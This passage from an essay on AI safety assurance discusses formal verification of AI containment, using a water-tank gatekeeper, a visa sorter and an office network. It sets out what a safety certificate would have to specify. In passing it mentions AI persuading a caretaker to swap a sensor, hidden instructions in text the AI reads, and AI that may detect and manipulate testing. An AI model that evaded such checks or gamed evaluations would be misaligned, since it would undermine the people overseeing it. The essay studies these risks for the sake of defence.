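- The sensor is never wrong by more than 3 litres.
- The valve closes within a minute of the gatekeeper's signal.

If the gatekeeper leaves the valve open, the reading was below 90, so the true level was below 93. A minute later it is below 95. If the gatekeeper then signals the valve to close, at most 2 more litres come in, and the level stays below 97. The tank can't overflow, whatever commands the AI sends. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or intelligence, so it would hold even for a superintelligence.

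It depends on the premises, and the set *W* leaves out some events that could make the tank overflow. A leaking pipe above the tank that added a litre a minute would make it overflow within minutes of the valve closing. An AI that could persuade the caretaker to replace the sensor with a worse one might also cause an overflow.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that the claim that the symbols describe the world can't itself be proved. He thinks useful models may be available for small, well-understood machines, but not for the threats people worry about most. To prove that no output of an AI will help someone make a dangerous virus or talk a voter out of voting, we would need a far more detailed model of cells or human minds than anyone has, as well as measurements of their present state.

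Supporters can reply that cautious assumptions in a world model can make up for ignorance. An engineer who isn't sure about leaks can let *W* include every leak of up to a litre a minute. The old gatekeeper then fails, because closing the valve no longer stops the water, but adding a drain that removes 2 litres a minute would make the proof work again. With human minds, the cautious assumption is that any message might persuade anyone of anything, so only an AI that sends no messages would pass. Caution works where the possibilities that can't be ruled out still leave the AI something useful to do.

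The system can also check its world model as it runs. If the level in the tank rises by more than the premises allow, one of them must be false, and the gatekeeper can open the drain and call an engineer without identifying which. Dalrymple and others who favour this approach want AI systems to switch to a simpler, safe mode whenever observations contradict the model. That protects against false premises that can be detected before the harm occurs, but not against a hidden flaw that an attacker uses only once.

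Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It chose applications such as balancing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good models. In late 2025 the agency dropped its plan for a new laboratory to train AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so quickly at mathematics. It concentrated instead on tools for writing world models and checking proofs. The change fits the critics' diagnosis, because as AI makes proofs easier to produce, a larger share of the difficulty lies in choosing true premises.

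### What a narrowness certificate would have to name

Drexler's boundaries, Yudkowsky's flags and Dalrymple's premises can all go into one document. *F* is the set of working strategies that an optimizer can find, and *L* is the observer's list. A certificate is true if every strategy in *F* that leads to the harm is on *L* or ruled out by a known bound. Whether it is true depends on four things besides the harm itself.

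*F* depends on what the optimizer can do, so the certificate has to list the whole interface, meaning every channel through which the system can receive or affect anything. A list of permitted commands is not enough, because it leaves out the inputs. The visa sorter's entry, for example, should include the fact that the sorter reads text written by strangers, since that text can contain hidden instructions.

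*F* also depends on how well the optimizer searches, so the certificate has to state how strong an optimizer it assumes. The entry can be "any" or a testable level, such as "no better at finding flaws than this model with this budget". An entry that said only "a skilled attacker" would mean something different every year. If a use involves more than one optimizer, such as the AI and an outsider trying to misuse it, each needs its own entry.

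The observer can't inspect *F* directly and has to infer it from a model of the domain, so the certificate must include that model and its premises in enough detail for a stranger to test them. For example, it should state that the sensor is accurate to 3 litres, because "the sensor is reliable" is too vague to test. The certificate should also record who compiled the list and how, because people who all think alike probably overlook the same things.

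Finally, any of these things can change after signing, so the certificate needs to list the events that void it. The table gives the entries for the visa sorter, the water tank and an office network.

| | Visa sorter | Water tank | Office network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ruled out | The sorter sends a document out of the office | The tank overflows | An outsider reads the payroll |
| Interface | Reads documents; outputs one of eight labels | Sends commands to the valve | Receives messages from the internet |
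| Strength assumed | Any | Any | No better than the strongest model used in the last test |
| Premises | The software discards every other output, and the computer has no other connection | Inflow, sensor and valve stay within their limits | The listed flaws are the only ones such an attacker could find |
| Void if | Anyone adds an output or a connection | The level rises too fast, or anyone changes the equipment | A stronger model appears, the software changes, or someone reports a new flaw |

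Only the third column needs a limit on strength, because it rests on a list while the first two rest on bounds. But the word "any" in the first column is justified only if the software that discards other outputs has no flaw the model could exploit. A program that compares a label with eight permitted ones can be a few lines long, and people have verified much larger programs, such as the seL4 kernel. If the check depended on a whole operating system with unknown flaws, the entry should be the same as for the office network.

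By this standard, the assessment that the European Commission wants for Article 6(3) is incomplete. It covers the system's purpose and the reasons for the exemption, which correspond to part of the interface and part of the model, but it doesn't have to cover how capable the system is. The draft does provide for one kind of voiding event, since a company that changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But replacing the model inside the visa sorter with a much stronger one, without changing its task, would not obviously require a new assessment.

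If-then commitments have the opposite gap. Developers measure a model's strength in detail, and their thresholds work like events that void a certificate, because developers have to make a new decision when a model crosses one. They can say much less about the interface, since a customer may connect the model to a diary, a bank account or a laboratory robot. A usable certificate for a particular hospital or bank would need the developer's evidence about the model and the customer's evidence about everything connected to it.

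### Certifying against models that don't exist yet

Nobody can say how capable the models of 2028 will be, which can make it hard to rely on a certificate that depends on an optimizer's strength. This is less of a problem for the AI system that the certificate covers than for its attackers, because a customer can insist on one fixed version of the system's model. Replacing that version then voids the certificate.

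A certificate requires an upper limit on what a model can do, but testing establishes only a lower limit, even if the model itself never changes. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it the wrong instructions, and users may later give it better tools. Anthropic also warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

One remedy is to test with a margin. Suppose the cost of finding a given flaw halves every four months. A flaw that costs $80,000 to find today will cost $10,000 to find in a year, after three halvings. An office that wants a certificate to hold for a year against attackers with $10,000 each should therefore spend $80,000 on its own search now and repair whatever it finds. Google DeepMind uses a margin for a similar reason, with early-warning tests meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level.

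The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that a larger budget can substitute for a better model, but neither assumption is safe. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 would have produced only about 16 working attacks with eight times as many attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A certificate based on the older model with an eightfold margin would have failed as soon as an attacker got access to the newer one.

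The release of a stronger model should therefore void the certificate even before its expiry date. But this rule doesn't cover unannounced models, because a company can't respond to a model that, for example, a foreign intelligence agency has built in secret. A certificate based on a tested level of strength gives no assurance against attackers with such models, and the certifier should state this in the certificate.

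The remaining option is to choose a harm for which the model's strength doesn't matter. Nobody can list everything that a shopping agent with internet access might do with its owner's money. But if the owner gives it a prepaid card with £100 on it and no other means of payment, it can spend at most £100, whether it uses this year's model or one from 2028. This assumes that the bank enforces the limit and that the agent can't borrow in the owner's name, both of which the owner can check with the bank. The certificate would cover only the loss of money through the card, so the agent might still order something dangerous for £20.
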